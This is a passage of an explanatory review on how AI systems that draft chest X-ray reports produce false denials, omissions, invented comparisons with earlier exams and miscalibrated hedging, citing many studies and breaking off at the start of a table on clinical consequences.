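Many image encoders come from models trained to match images with texts, such as OpenAI's CLIP. Training raises the similarity score of each true pair in a batch and lowers the score of every other combination. "Pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" share their most distinctive word, so a model can match most pairs by topic and largely ignore the "no". Ko and Park point out that if two healthy patients have identical reports, training treats each X-ray as a mismatch for the other's report, even though that report describes it correctly.

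In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested how negation affects models' accuracy on X-rays from CheXpert. The models first had to choose whether an X-ray showed lung opacity or atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), and then whether or not it showed lung opacity. Accuracy was lower on the second task by 15.8% for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% for CONCH, though CONCH is a model for microscope slides. A text-only model clearly distinguished affirmed from negated phrases, which suggests that the weakness comes from matching images with text rather than from representing negation.

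*Bi-MCQ* (Kim and Lee, 2026) scored how well X-rays matched the sentences "There is [disease]" and "There is no [disease]". For the second sentence, a model called KAD had an AUROC of 0.242 on a large public test set, which is below chance. About three times in four, KAD matched the sentence denying a disease more closely to an X-ray with that disease than to one without it.

*NAST* (Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti, 2026) tested seven medical models on two wordings of the same fact, such as "No pneumonia is seen" and "Aerated alveoli are seen" (the lung's air sacs contain air). All seven did worse with the negated wording. *CXR-Retrieve* (Erez, Kimhi and colleagues, 2026) studied searches for X-rays that show one finding but not another, such as "atelectasis and no pneumonia".

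All of these researchers except Alhamoud and colleagues retrained models and measured the result on chest X-rays:

| Study | Chest X-ray test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and Park | Chose the true report over one that denied a finding on the X-ray (chance 50%) | 75.4% | 96.5% |
| Ko and Park | Chose the true report over one with that finding's sentence deleted (chance 50%) | 72.4% | 80.1% |
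| Kim and Lee | Matched "There is no [disease]" to the right X-rays, CARZero model (AUROC, chance 0.5) | 0.429 | 0.836 |
| Abbasi and colleagues | Accuracy lost through negated wording, general CLIP model | 15.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Erez and colleagues | Share of top five search results that fit "A and no B" | 20.0% | 42.0% |

These gains are probably smaller than they look. Ko and Park found their 96.5% suspiciously high and thought the model might have learned to spot unnatural denials instead of using the image. They therefore added the deleted-sentence test, which showed a much smaller improvement. On a Spanish collection, Kim and Lee's method did little for another model, MedKLIP, whose scores stayed near chance. In Erez's test, only 2.7% of the original model's results showed both findings. Most of its failures were X-rays without the requested finding, so the test measures more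 than negation. Alhamoud and colleagues also raised CLIP's score on a four-option test from 39.2% to 54.4% by retraining it, but the test used photographs.

None of these experiments involved a model that writes reports. Poor handling of negation could still affect a draft if the drafting software uses an encoder from a matching model, or if it retrieves the existing report that best matches the image instead of writing a new one. The number of false denials and affirmations that arise this way is unknown. There is more direct evidence that perception and stock phrasing cause errors in drafts.

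### One "no" for several findings

Radiologists often deny several findings at once, as in "No consolidation, pneumothorax or effusion". A model writing such a sentence chooses "No" before it names any of the findings. After "No consolidation, pneumothorax or", it might give "effusion" a probability of 0.95 (an invented figure) because the training reports nearly always continue that way. To report an effusion, it would have had to end the list earlier and begin a new sentence. The training loss counts this "No" as one word, although it denies three findings.

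Planning the findings before writing the report does not always prevent the error. *Positive, Negative, or Unmentioned* (2026) presents a chest CT model that first marks each finding to be affirmed, denied or left out. For one patient, the plan was to deny thickening of the pericardium, the sac around the heart, and to affirm fluid in it (effusion). To deny the thickening, the model used a stock sentence that denies both, "Pericardial effusion-thickening was not observed". The software then treated the effusion as already covered, and the report never stated that it was present. The paper gives this as a single failure case, so it does not show how common the error is.

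A draft can also contradict itself. Its findings section might describe a small left pneumothorax while its impression reads "No acute cardiopulmonary process". The decoder's input includes the findings when it writes the impression, but the stock phrase is so common in the training reports that the decoder may write it anyway, and the training loss has no term that compares the two sections. The sections can also disagree when separate software writes the impression.

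Such contradictions seem to be rare. Wang and Li counted 149 self-contradictions among 44,888 errors, about 0.3%. Their count includes conflicts anywhere in an output, not only between findings and impression, but leaves out GPT-5.1's contradictions because they did not classify that model's errors in enough detail. A reader can notice a contradiction without looking at the X-ray, but would need the X-ray to notice a false denial that fits the rest of the draft.

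### Comparisons with X-rays the model never received

Radiologists usually compare a new X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, so their reports often contain words such as "unchanged", "new" and "stable". *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) explains how a model trained on these reports without the earlier images comes to make false comparisons. If a radiologist wrote "unchanged left effusion", the loss penalises the model for giving "unchanged" a low probability. The model therefore learns how often radiologists use the word for similar X-rays and uses it about as often. A better image encoder would not help, because the new X-ray alone does not show whether the effusion has changed.

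*Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (2022) found references to non-existent earlier reports in the output of several early systems, including one that retrieves existing reports. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0% of the generated reports referred to earlier ones that the model had never received. The researchers deleted every sentence containing these references from the training reports and trained the model again. The invented references fell by 99.8%, but a score for clinical accuracy fell by 4.0%, probably because the deleted sentences had also taught the model something about the findings. The researchers suggest that rewriting the sentences, so that "unchanged effusion" becomes "effusion", might avoid some of that loss.

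Another approach retrains a finished model on pairs of reports, one that refers to an earlier examination and one that doesn't, so that it learns to prefer the second. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) describes this method. Radiologists who checked 165 AI reports for the study found an average of 0.63 sentences per report that referred to an earlier examination. According to Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology*, the retraining cut such references 4.8-fold without loss of clinical accuracy. Giving the model the earlier X-ray, as Northwestern does, removes the cause of these false references, though the model can still misjudge what has changed.

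### Dropped and inserted "no" in dictation

Radiologists' own reports can also reverse a finding when speech-recognition software mistranscribes their dictation. If the software drops the "no" from "no pneumothorax", the report affirms a finding that the radiologist meant to deny. If it inserts a "no", the report denies a finding that the radiologist saw. Dropping the "no" before a list of three findings can falsely affirm all three. Studies of dictation tend to count all wrong words together, and a reliable error rate for "no" alone is hard to find, so dictated reports can't yet be compared fairly with AI drafts on this error.

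A radiologist who has dictated a report has already looked at the X-ray and formed an opinion, so rereading the text may be enough to reveal a dictation error. When an AI draft wrongly denies a finding, the radiologist may not have formed an opinion yet, and the sentence usually fits the rest of the draft, so the radiologist can find the error only by checking the image. A radiologist who edits an AI draft by voice is exposed to both kinds of error.

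## Why do drafts leave findings out?

A model can leave out a finding, as it can deny one, because the encoder misses it or the decoder never writes it down. A cause specific to omissions is that models learn to write from radiologists' reports, which leave out some of what the radiologists see.

### Gaps in the training reports

When an intensive care team asks whether a tube is in the right place, the radiologist may report the tube and leave out a mildly enlarged heart. *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) describes such choices as a limit on what a model can learn to report.

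*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the original reports in CheXpert, Stanford's public chest X-ray collection, left findings out. Two radiologists reread a set of the X-rays, and the researchers counted a finding as present if either reader thought it definitely or probably was. The original reports failed to mention 16 of 142 pleural effusions (11%), 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis (38%) and 14 of 32 enlarged hearts (44%). The true omission rates may be lower, because one reader's "probably" was enough to count a finding as present.

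The training loss penalizes a model for predicting a finding that the radiologist's report leaves out. If the report goes straight from the tube to the lungs, any probability the model gives to "Enlarged" at that point is taken from the report's actual next word, which raises the loss.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether gaps in training reports cause omissions by deleting correct mentions of effusions and enlarged hearts from 10%, 20% or 30% of the reports that contained them. They then trained MedGemma on pairs of drafts, one stating the finding and one leaving it out. If the report didn't mention the finding, they treated the draft without it as the better one. The model left out more findings when more had been deleted from the reports.

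Their remedy treats silence as unknown. If α is the share of all patients who have the finding, the corrected loss is:

loss = α × (penalty for omitting it, where the report mentions it) + (penalty for stating it, on all X-rays) − α × (penalty for stating it, where the report mentions it)

The middle term penalises the model for stating the finding in any patient, and the last term subtracts the share of that penalty that comes from patients who have it. With this loss, sensitivity stayed at about 76% even after the researchers deleted 30% of the mentions. The subtraction is valid only if the cases radiologists mention resemble the ones they leave out. In real reports this was not true of enlarged hearts, perhaps because radiologists leave out mild cases, and the correction did not help there.

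Preparing the training data can also add false denials to reports that simply didn't mention a finding. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes MAIRA-X, a drafting model that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, trained on about two million X-ray examinations. In 9% of the reports, the findings were four words or fewer, and the researchers judged these reports to be normal. On radiologists' advice, they replaced each one with a template: "The lungs are clear. Normal cardiomediastinal silhouette. No pneumothorax or pleural effusion." If the radiologist had not mentioned a small effusion, the model learned from a report stating that there was none.

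### Rare, small and faint findings

Radiologists write "No pneumothorax" so often that a model which misses a pneumothorax will usually write it too. They seldom write "No miliary nodules", so a model that misses those nodules is more likely not to mention them. Every model in the Korean emergency study missed miliary nodules.

Models see fewer examples of rare findings than of common ones, so they have less chance to learn what rare findings look like. *MonteRET* (2026), a paper on chest CT reports, attributes the poor detection of less common conditions partly to this imbalance. Its system predicts which conditions a patient may have, retrieves existing reports that mention them and supplies these to the model, which then misses fewer findings. *Ran Score* (2026) found that the best of the X-ray drafting models it tested, LLM-RG4, still missed some rare abnormalities. Many researchers also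 train or score their models with CheXbert, a labeler that recognises only 14 categories, so omitting a finding outside those categories doesn't affect the score.

Shrinking the image removes detail before the model processes it. The software for MAIRA-X reduces the short side of each X-ray to 518 pixels, and the encoder divides the result into squares 14 pixels wide. If the short side covers 35 cm of the patient, each square covers about 9.5 mm, so a 5 mm nodule is about half as wide as one square.

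Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, measured how image resolution affects classifiers, using 816,183 X-rays. Enlarging the input from 224 to 512 pixels a side mostly helped with small lesions and findings defined by a faint edge, and made little difference for large structures. Most of the overall gains were only one or two points of AUROC. Increasing it further to 1,024 pixels brought a significant gain in 2 of 15 comparisons. Buyukdemirci and Saritas (2026), in *Impact of Input Resolution on Mammographic Mass Detection*, found that higher resolution also helped more with small masses in breast X-rays, improving the detection score by 0.074 for the smallest third of masses and by 0.007 for the middle third. Low resolution therefore probably explains some missed nodules, but a drafting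 model that already works at 518 pixels may gain little from larger images.

### Drafts that stop early

Radiologists who have found one abnormality are less likely to report a second, an effect known as satisfaction of search. Eye-tracking studies show that they have often looked directly at the one they missed. A decoder can also leave out a second finding, but for a different reason. After each sentence it calculates the probability that the report ends there, and many of the reports it learned from are short, so a draft may describe a large effusion and end before mentioning a broken rib.

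There is little direct evidence that drafting models stop early. In the *RadMatch* benchmark (2026), the best drafting models stated 60% of the significant findings in radiologists' reports for a collection of mostly normal X-rays, which averaged 0.65 such findings per report, and 49% for MIMIC-CXR, which averaged 2.9. Early stopping would lower the share on X-rays with more findings, but those X-rays are also harder to read. In two failure cases from *MMRad-22K* (2026), the draft gave a reasonable overall picture but left out a lesser finding, such as a thin opacity at the base of the left lung.

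A length limit can also cut a draft short. The software for *CPVB-RG* stops at 100 tokens, which may be too few for a patient with several tubes. MAIRA-X has a limit of 800 tokens, more than any report in its data.

A narrow instruction can also make a model leave findings out. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested four general-purpose models on 64 written radiology scenarios, each pairing a lung nodule with a dangerous second finding, such as a tension pneumothorax. When asked for all significant findings, the models mentioned the second finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in 8% of scenarios and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the four, in 53%. The models worked from text and did not draft reports, but a drafting model that is told the reason for the examination might leave findings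 out in the same way.

### Missing history and earlier X-rays

A model has less reason to mention a faint opacity in someone with a fever if it isn't given the patient's history, and it cannot report that an effusion has doubled in size without the previous X-ray.

The CPVB-RG study added these inputs one at a time and measured how well the drafts agreed with radiologists' reports on 14 findings. The measure, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the radiologists' findings that appear in the draft with the share of the draft's findings that appear in the radiologists' reports.

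| Input to the model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Current X-ray only | 0.311 |
| Plus an earlier X-ray, without marking which is older | 0.298 |
| Plus the order of the two | 0.347 |
| Plus clinical text, such as the reason for the examination | 0.471 |
| Plus a new component for combining these inputs | 0.515 |

The clinical text brought the largest improvement. However, the drafts were judged against the radiologist's report, so some of the gain may come from the model learning which findings a radiologist would mention for a given request. Sharma and colleagues give MAIRA-X the reason for the examination partly so that it can select what is relevant to the question. A model that does this well may also learn to leave out an enlarged heart when the request is about a tube.

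### How often drafts leave something out

Most studies combine omissions with other misses, but Sharma and colleagues counted them separately when they tested MAIRA-X on 600 examinations at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota. They chose half of the examinations to resemble the hospital's emergency and inpatient work, and the other half because the X-rays showed tubes or lines. Three radiologists, two senior and one in training, checked each AI draft and each original report without knowing which was which. An omission was a whole missing sentence. A sentence error was anything the reviewer could fix by changing or deleting a sentence, so it covered both false affirmations and false denials. An error was critical if it might affect the patient's care or required contacting the clinician.

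After excluding 39 examinations with incomplete reviews, the researchers had 1,683 reviews of each kind of report:

| | Radiologists' reports | MAIRA-X drafts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| At least one sentence error | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| At least one critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| No changes needed | 84.6% | 79.3% |
| Errors per report | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Critical errors per report | 0.03 | 0.06 |

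Most of the gap between the drafts and the originals came from omissions. The difference in sentence errors was small enough to be due to chance.

In drafts and originals alike, more than 80% of the errors were flagged by only one of the three reviewers. The three most senior radiologists then re-examined every report with a critical flag and decided by majority. They found critical errors in 3.1% of the drafts and 1.2% of the originals. This stricter count lowered both rates but widened the relative gap between them. All nine reviewers worked at the Mayo Clinic, and MAIRA-X was trained on the clinic's reports, so it might do worse elsewhere.

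Omissions were also the most common fault in the 135-case test of *CPVB-RG*. In 39 drafts (28.9%), the only faults were minor omissions, while 14 drafts had more serious faults. One draft correctly reported fluid in the lungs but did not mention the patient's enlarged heart. The researchers stratified the sample across 14 categories of finding, so the 28.9% does not estimate the rate among ordinary patients. One radiologist made each first assessment and two others reviewed it, so the three opinions were not independent.

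### Tubes and lines

Tubes and lines carry air, food and drugs into seriously ill patients, drain fluid and monitor the heart. A chest X-ray is the usual first check that the tip is in the right place, and a misplaced tip may need moving at once. In the Mayo Clinic data, 24% of examinations showed at least one tube or line, and the reports on those examinations mentioned two on average. A draft that lists three of a patient's four tubes can easily look complete.

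Errors about tubes and lines, which include wrong positions as well as omissions, made up 31.1% of the errors in MAIRA-X's drafts and 38.4% of those in the original reports. They made up 43.4% of the critical errors in the two kinds of report combined. These shares would be lower in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately included many patients with tubes.

Only 7.7% of the tubes in the Mayo Clinic reports were misplaced. The researchers doubled the number of such cases in MAIRA-X's training data, but the model was still weak at recognising them. Sharma and colleagues advise radiologists to check every tube position on the image themselves.

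### Why an omission is hard to notice

When a draft leaves out a finding, the radiologist has no sentence to check against the X-ray. To find the omission, the radiologist has to search the whole image as if there were no draft, then compare the result with the text. Sharma and colleagues warn that someone who knows a draft came from AI may approve it too early and miss what it left out.

Blanket phrases make it harder to tell a finding that was left out from one that was denied. "Lungs are clear" implies that there is no pneumonia, nodule or collapsed lobe, without naming any of them. One report in the Mayo Clinic study ended with "Chest otherwise negative", although the patient still had a small pleural effusion. The reviewer recorded an omission, but a clinician would take the phrase to mean there was no effusion.

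Software also has difficulty interpreting findings that a list doesn't mention. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) had a model fill in a list of 12 findings for each X-ray. It left at least one blank on 59% of the lists, despite instructions to cover all 12. Eight other models then judged sentences such as "No pleural effusion" from the lists alone. When the list did not mention the finding and the original report indicated that it was absent, one model accepted the denial 1% of the time and another 97%. Entering every blank as "absent" made seven of the eight models accept nearly all denials of unmentioned findings, including about 90% or more of those that contradicted the original report.

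### What a longer draft costs

A model could avoid omissions by stating every possible finding on every X-ray, but its drafts would be useless. Each finding that a draft covers is another chance to report something the patient doesn't have. Suppose a model wrongly reports each finding in 1% of healthy patients, independently of the others. About 10% of healthy patients will then have at least one false finding in their drafts if the model covers 10 findings, and about 44% if it covers 57.

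Kobayashi and colleagues found this trade-off when they retrained models to mention more findings. Sensitivity generally rose, but specificity fell slightly in some models, and the balance depended on the value assumed for α. *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a model with an adjustable setting for this balance, and suggests favouring completeness in screening and fewer false findings in diagnostic tests. However, screening is where each extra case found brings the most false alarms.

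Longer drafts also take radiologists more time to read. At 250 words a minute, the median MedGemma draft of 275 words takes just over a minute, and a ten-word AIRead draft takes a few seconds. Sharma and colleagues did not time their reviewers, so their study does not show whether checking a fuller draft is quicker than dictating a report.

Much of the extra length in exhaustive reports comes from normal findings, which clinicians may not need. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, rewrote radiologists' reports in other styles, including one that drops most normal findings. Radiologists judged that 98.8% of the rewritten reports would lead to the same clinical decisions as the originals. But a radiologist had already checked for the findings those reports left out. An AI draft that lists absent findings at least gives the person editing it something to compare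 with the image. If the model has missed a rib fracture, however, the longer draft will probably include "No rib fracture", and a clinician may trust it more than a draft that doesn't mention rib fractures.

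## What goes wrong when a draft says "possible" or "cannot exclude"?

A draft can name the right finding and still mislead by expressing too much or too little doubt. According to MIT News' *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports*, a doctor who reads "possible pneumonia" might order a CT scan to check, while one who reads "likely pneumonia" might prescribe antibiotics immediately.

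### When doubt belongs in a report

A white patch at the base of a lung can be pneumonia, a partly collapsed lobe or fluid, and one X-ray often cannot show which. McCoubrie (2026) notes in *The rules of actionable reporting* that nearly every examination leaves some doubt, because radiologists reason in probabilities. A report that stated pneumonia as fact would overstate what the image shows.

How much doubt is reasonable depends on the finding and on image quality. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,473 reports from MIMIC-CXR. Radiologists expressed doubt in 214 of 439 mentions of pneumonia (49%) but in only 11 of 908 mentions of pneumothorax (1%). Most of the pneumothorax mentions were routine statements that none was present. Pneumonia is also harder to confirm from an image, because the diagnosis depends partly on symptoms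 and blood tests. In *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of step-by-step written readings of chest X-rays, 84% of the readings of suboptimal images expressed doubt, compared with 44% for optimal ones.

Many radiologists use "hedging" as a criticism. McCoubrie quotes a definition of it as "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment". Most research on reports uses the word more broadly, for any phrase that expresses doubt. A hedge becomes an error when it does not fit the image, which can happen in several ways:

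- **Overconfidence.** The draft reads "Right lower lobe pneumonia", but the image fits a collapsed lobe equally well.
- **Needless hedging.** The draft reads "Possible pneumothorax", but the edge of the collapsed lung is plain to see.
- **A hedge on the wrong finding.** The radiologist would write "Right lower lobe opacity, which may represent pneumonia", and the draft reads "Possible right lower lobe opacity, consistent with pneumonia". The opacity is obvious and its cause is not, so the draft has them the wrong way round.

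Radiologists sometimes hedge for reasons unrelated to the image. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* lists fear of legal trouble and a wish to soften bad news among these reasons. McCoubrie cites evidence that defensive hedging does not protect radiologists from liability. A drafting model learns the hedged wording regardless of why radiologists used it.

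### What the phrases mean to writers and readers

*How sure are you, doctor?*, by Panicek and Hricak, describes a fixed scale of certainty that Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, developed in 2009 and prints in every radiology report. For *How certain are radiologists*, Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues then asked radiologists at a large teaching hospital to place 26 phrases on a similar five-point scale, and 54 replied. The table shows some of their scores beside the Sloan Kettering phrases.

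| Probability (score) | Sloan Kettering phrase | Mean scores from 54 radiologists (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% (5) | "Consistent with" | "Consistent with" 4.60 (0.66) |
| About 75% (4) | "Suspicious for", "probable" | "Suspicious" 3.84 (0.43), "likely" 3.67 (0.52) |
| About 50% (3) | "Possible" | "May represent" 3.07 (0.46), "possibly" 2.77 (0.61) |
| About 25% (2) | "Less likely" | "Unlikely" 1.84 (0.37), "not excluded" 1.56 (0.74) |
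| Under 10% (1) | "Unlikely" | "Very unlikely" 1.00 (0.00) |

These radiologists took "pneumothorax not excluded" to mean a lower chance of pneumothorax than "pneumothorax unlikely". They also disagreed more about "not excluded" than about any other phrase. Its average score was 1.56 with a standard deviation of 0.74, which is possible only if at least one radiologist scored it 3 or higher, meaning a chance of 50% or more. One reader could therefore take the phrase in a draft to mean "almost certainly not", while another could take it to mean "as likely as not".

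Clinicians seem to read most phrases much as radiologists do when both use the same five-step scale. Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, surveyed 32 radiologists and 42 emergency physicians about 18 phrases. The two groups differed significantly only on "compatible with", which radiologists took to mean a higher probability than emergency physicians did. With so few respondents, the survey could have missed smaller differences.

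Agreement looks much worse when people have to rank phrases against one another. In *Communication in radiology*, da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022) asked 56 radiologists and 50 referring physicians at a Brazilian cancer centre to rank ten terms from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). Kappa was between 0.10 and 0.35. On average, the radiologists ranked "suspicious" well above "possible" (8.20 against 6.93), but the referring physicians ranked "possible" slightly above "suspicious" (7.79 against 7.44). The radiologists' ranks for "compatible" ran from 1 to 10. Some may have reversed the scale, and swapping near-synonyms in a ranking lowers measured agreement. The terms were probably in Portuguese, so the averages may not apply to English reports.

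Readers also differ in how they interpret phrases that deny a finding. Whitehead, Forbess and Lee (2013), in *Radiology Reports*, compared 33 radiologists with 67 other respondents, including medical students, and found that the two groups disagreed on 10 of 36 words and phrases. These included "probable" and "suggestive of", but also "no apparent" and "none detected".

Patients can now often read their own reports, and they interpret some phrases differently from radiologists. In a survey described in AuntMinnie's *For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear*, patients gave "consistent with metastatic disease" a median likelihood score of 3, while radiologists gave it 4. However, *Interpretive differences between patients and radiologists regarding the diagnostic confidence* (2017) found that patients and radiologists both gave "cannot exclude cancer" the lowest likelihood.

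According to Radiology Business, a trade news site, 43% of radiology reports of all types in one study contained at least one certainty phrase. Only 3% of those phrases were ones that radiologists and referring physicians had interpreted alike in earlier research, and most of that 3% expressed near-certainty, such as "diagnostic of".

A fixed scale addresses this by giving each phrase one meaning. In da Silva's survey, 86% of the referring physicians and 68% of the radiologists fully supported having one. Health Imaging reports that a certainty lexicon sharply cut the number of expressions radiologists used. But da Silva and colleagues say Sloan Kettering needed five years to phase in its scale, and McCoubrie says such lexicons are still not widely used. He prefers to use the conclusion to explain the doubt in ordinary words, as if talking to the clinician.

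Drafting software could easily use only five phrases to express certainty. That would settle what "probable" means, but the model would still have to use the word for findings that are present about 75% of the time.

### One label for many degrees of doubt

Before models wrote full reports, researchers had to decide how to treat hedged findings when they trained image classifiers. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes the labeler built for Stanford's collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. The labeler searches each report for phrases that express doubt before it searches for denials. Otherwise, the word "exclude" in "cannot exclude pneumothorax" would trigger the rule for denials. It then gives each finding one label per report. A clear affirmation outweighs any hedged mention, and a hedged mention outweighs a denial.

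"Uncertain" was a common label. For pneumonia it appeared in 15,658 examinations, more than three times the 4,576 labelled positive. Irvin and colleagues compared five ways of using these labels in training: ignoring them, counting them all as negative, counting them all as positive, having a first model estimate the missing answers, and treating "uncertain" as a separate class. The table gives the results of the three simplest options on 200 X-rays that three radiologists had read.

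| Finding | Labelled positive | Labelled uncertain | AUROC: ignored | AUROC: counted as negative | AUROC: counted as positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 29,333 | 29,377 | 0.818 | 0.811 | 0.858 |
| Consolidation | 12,730 | 23,976 | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.899 |
| Pleural effusion | 75,696 | 9,419 | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.934 |

Counting "uncertain" as positive gave the best result for atelectasis and the worst for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus). This may be because atelectasis is usually present when radiologists hedge about it, while consolidation often is not. The confidence intervals overlap, so the results only suggest that no single rule suits every finding. Researchers were still choosing among these options in *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025).

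The label also conceals how much doubt there was. Rabaey and colleagues replaced it with a probability. Four language models compared pairs of sentences containing 42 common hedging phrases and chose the one that expressed more certainty. A method for ranking video-game players turned these comparisons into a score μ for each phrase. Two radiologists then gave probabilities for the phrases at the two ends, averaging 17% for "less likely" and 84% for "most likely". The researchers fitted a curve through those two points:

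probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.089 × (μ − 24.89)))

The researchers scored each hedged sentence in the same way, because context can change what a phrase conveys. "Probably pneumonia given patient history" expresses a different level of certainty from "probably pneumonia". Scores for hedged mentions of pneumonia ranged from 10% to 87%, with an average of 42%, but a labeler would have marked them all "uncertain". Six doctors judged 50 pairs of phrases and agreed with the ranking 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The percentages are less reliable than the ranking because they depend on two radiologists.

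### How a model copies the hedge without the probability

A drafting model learns hedging phrases directly from radiologists' reports, without needing labels. Training rewards the model for matching the radiologists' words, whether or not the patient had the disease. If the decoder gives "likely" a probability of 0.6 and "possible" 0.3, those are estimates of which word a radiologist would have written, and the 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of pneumonia.

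The choice of hedging word depends partly on the writer. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, found that radiologists at one Boston hospital had strong personal preferences, with one often writing "may" and another "likely". A model trained on both radiologists' reports will tend to use the wording that is more common for similar images.

A drafting model can copy radiologists' style perfectly and still change what a phrase means. Suppose, using invented figures, that radiologists write "likely pneumonia" for 100 of 1,000 X-rays, and CT confirms pneumonia in 75 of the 100. A model with a weaker encoder also writes "likely pneumonia" for 100 of the X-rays. Only 60 of these are among the radiologists' 100, and 45 of those patients have pneumonia. The other 40 only look similar, and 4 of those patients have pneumonia. The model uses the phrase as often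 as the radiologists do, but it is right 49% of the time instead of 75%.

Scoring methods can miss errors of certainty. If a labeler counts uncertain findings as present, "possible pneumothorax" and "large pneumothorax" get the same score, so training on that score does not teach a model to choose carefully between them. RadMatch counts these errors separately.

Software can also change how certain a report sounds after the first draft, for example when a language model turns the findings into an impression. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies this kind of distortion in text rewritten by language models, using 800 MIMIC-CXR reports with at least one uncertain sentence in the findings. If "may represent pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia" in the impression, a clinician who reads only the impression won't know that the finding was uncertain.

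### Checking whether "likely" is likely enough

A reader or model is calibrated if the probabilities they express match how often the finding is present. If "likely" means 75%, about 75 of every 100 findings described that way should be present. The reader or model is overconfident if CT confirms only 60 of them and underconfident if it confirms 90.

Expected calibration error (ECE) combines the gaps for all the phrases:

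ECE = Σ p × |r − g|

For each phrase, p is the share of all findings described with it, r is the proportion of those findings that were present, and g is the probability the phrase expresses. The example calculation uses 400 invented findings.

| Phrase | Probability expressed (g) | Findings | Present on CT | Proportion present (r) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Consistent with" | 95% | 200 | 180 | 90% | 5 points |
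| "Likely" | 75% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 15 points |
| "Possible" | 50% | 100 | 65 | 65% | 15 points |

ECE = (0.5 × 0.05) + (0.25 × 0.15) + (0.25 × 0.15) = 0.10

On average, the wording is off by ten percentage points. But a low expected calibration error (ECE) does not make a report useful. If half the patients in a department had pneumonia, a model that wrote "possible pneumonia" for everyone, meaning a 50% chance, would have an ECE of zero, but its reports would not show which patients had the disease.

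Wang and colleagues applied this idea to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The scans in each pair took place within 12 hours of each other, and they treated the CT report as the truth. Because people interpret phrases such as "may represent" differently, the researchers used a survey of 142 radiologists to give each phrase a range of probabilities. The range for "may represent" spread widely around 50%, while "consistent with" fell mostly between 90% and 100%. Each finding therefore counted partly towards several levels of probability.

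The radiologists tended to be underconfident when they used words such as "possibly" and overconfident with words such as "likely". They were also underconfident about atelectasis, which fits the CheXpert result, and overconfident about infection. One limit of these results is that a language model extracted the findings from the reports and made some mistakes. Its accuracy was 97% on X-ray reports and 91% on CT reports in a small hand-checked set. The CT reports also contained hedges, and patients who have both scans within 12 hours are unlikely to be typical.

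A model that copied these radiologists' phrases perfectly would copy their miscalibration too. To correct the miscalibration, Wang and colleagues propose a set of substitutions for each finding. For fluid in the lungs, they recommend writing "may" in some cases where the radiologist wrote "present" or "likely". For atelectasis, they recommend "may" in some cases where the radiologist wrote "absent". These changes lowered the calibration error on reports set aside for testing. Nobody has yet tested whether radiologists would accept such advice or could follow it.

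Software can make the substitutions automatically. On general-knowledge questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions, the method cut the ECE of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 0.22 to 0.10. Wang and colleagues did not test models that draft X-ray reports. A department could test one by comparing its unsigned drafts with same-day CT reports, though it would need enough examples of each phrase for each finding.

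### A list of possibilities that hides the diagnosis

The most common hedging expression in Rabaey and colleagues' reports was "or", used 373 times, compared with 239 for "likely". A short list such as "atelectasis or pneumonia" is often the fairest description of an opacity, but a long list can be a way to avoid a diagnosis. *Radiology reporting*, an article on how radiologists write, quotes a spoof news story about a "master radiologist" who raised every known disorder as a possibility.

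MedGemma did something similar with the 26-year-old man in the Seoul emergency-department study whose large pneumothorax Lingshu left out. MedGemma's draft mentioned the pneumothorax. The escaped air had squashed the lung, which made it look paler than normal. Lim and colleagues considered this collapse obvious, but the draft described the pale area as a mass or tumour, infection, fluid or consolidation. The pneumothorax explained everything on the image, but the draft listed it with four other problems that the man did not have.

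RADPEER does little to discourage such lists, and this helped MedGemma get the lowest 3b rate of the four open models. A list joined by "or" also does not show which possibility is most likely. If exactly one of the four explanations had to be true, their probabilities would have averaged 25%, but for this patient all four should have been close to zero.

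## How would each kind of error change a patient's care?

An error in a report harms a patient only if it changes what somebody does next, such as inserting a chest drain, starting a tube feed or sending the patient home. No published case appears to link patient harm to an AI-drafted chest X-ray report. The best evidence comes from mistakes people made reading X-rays, some of which official investigators have reconstructed in detail.

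The table shows what each error could lead to if nobody corrects it.

| Finding | False affirmation | False denial or omission | Hedging error | How soon it matters |
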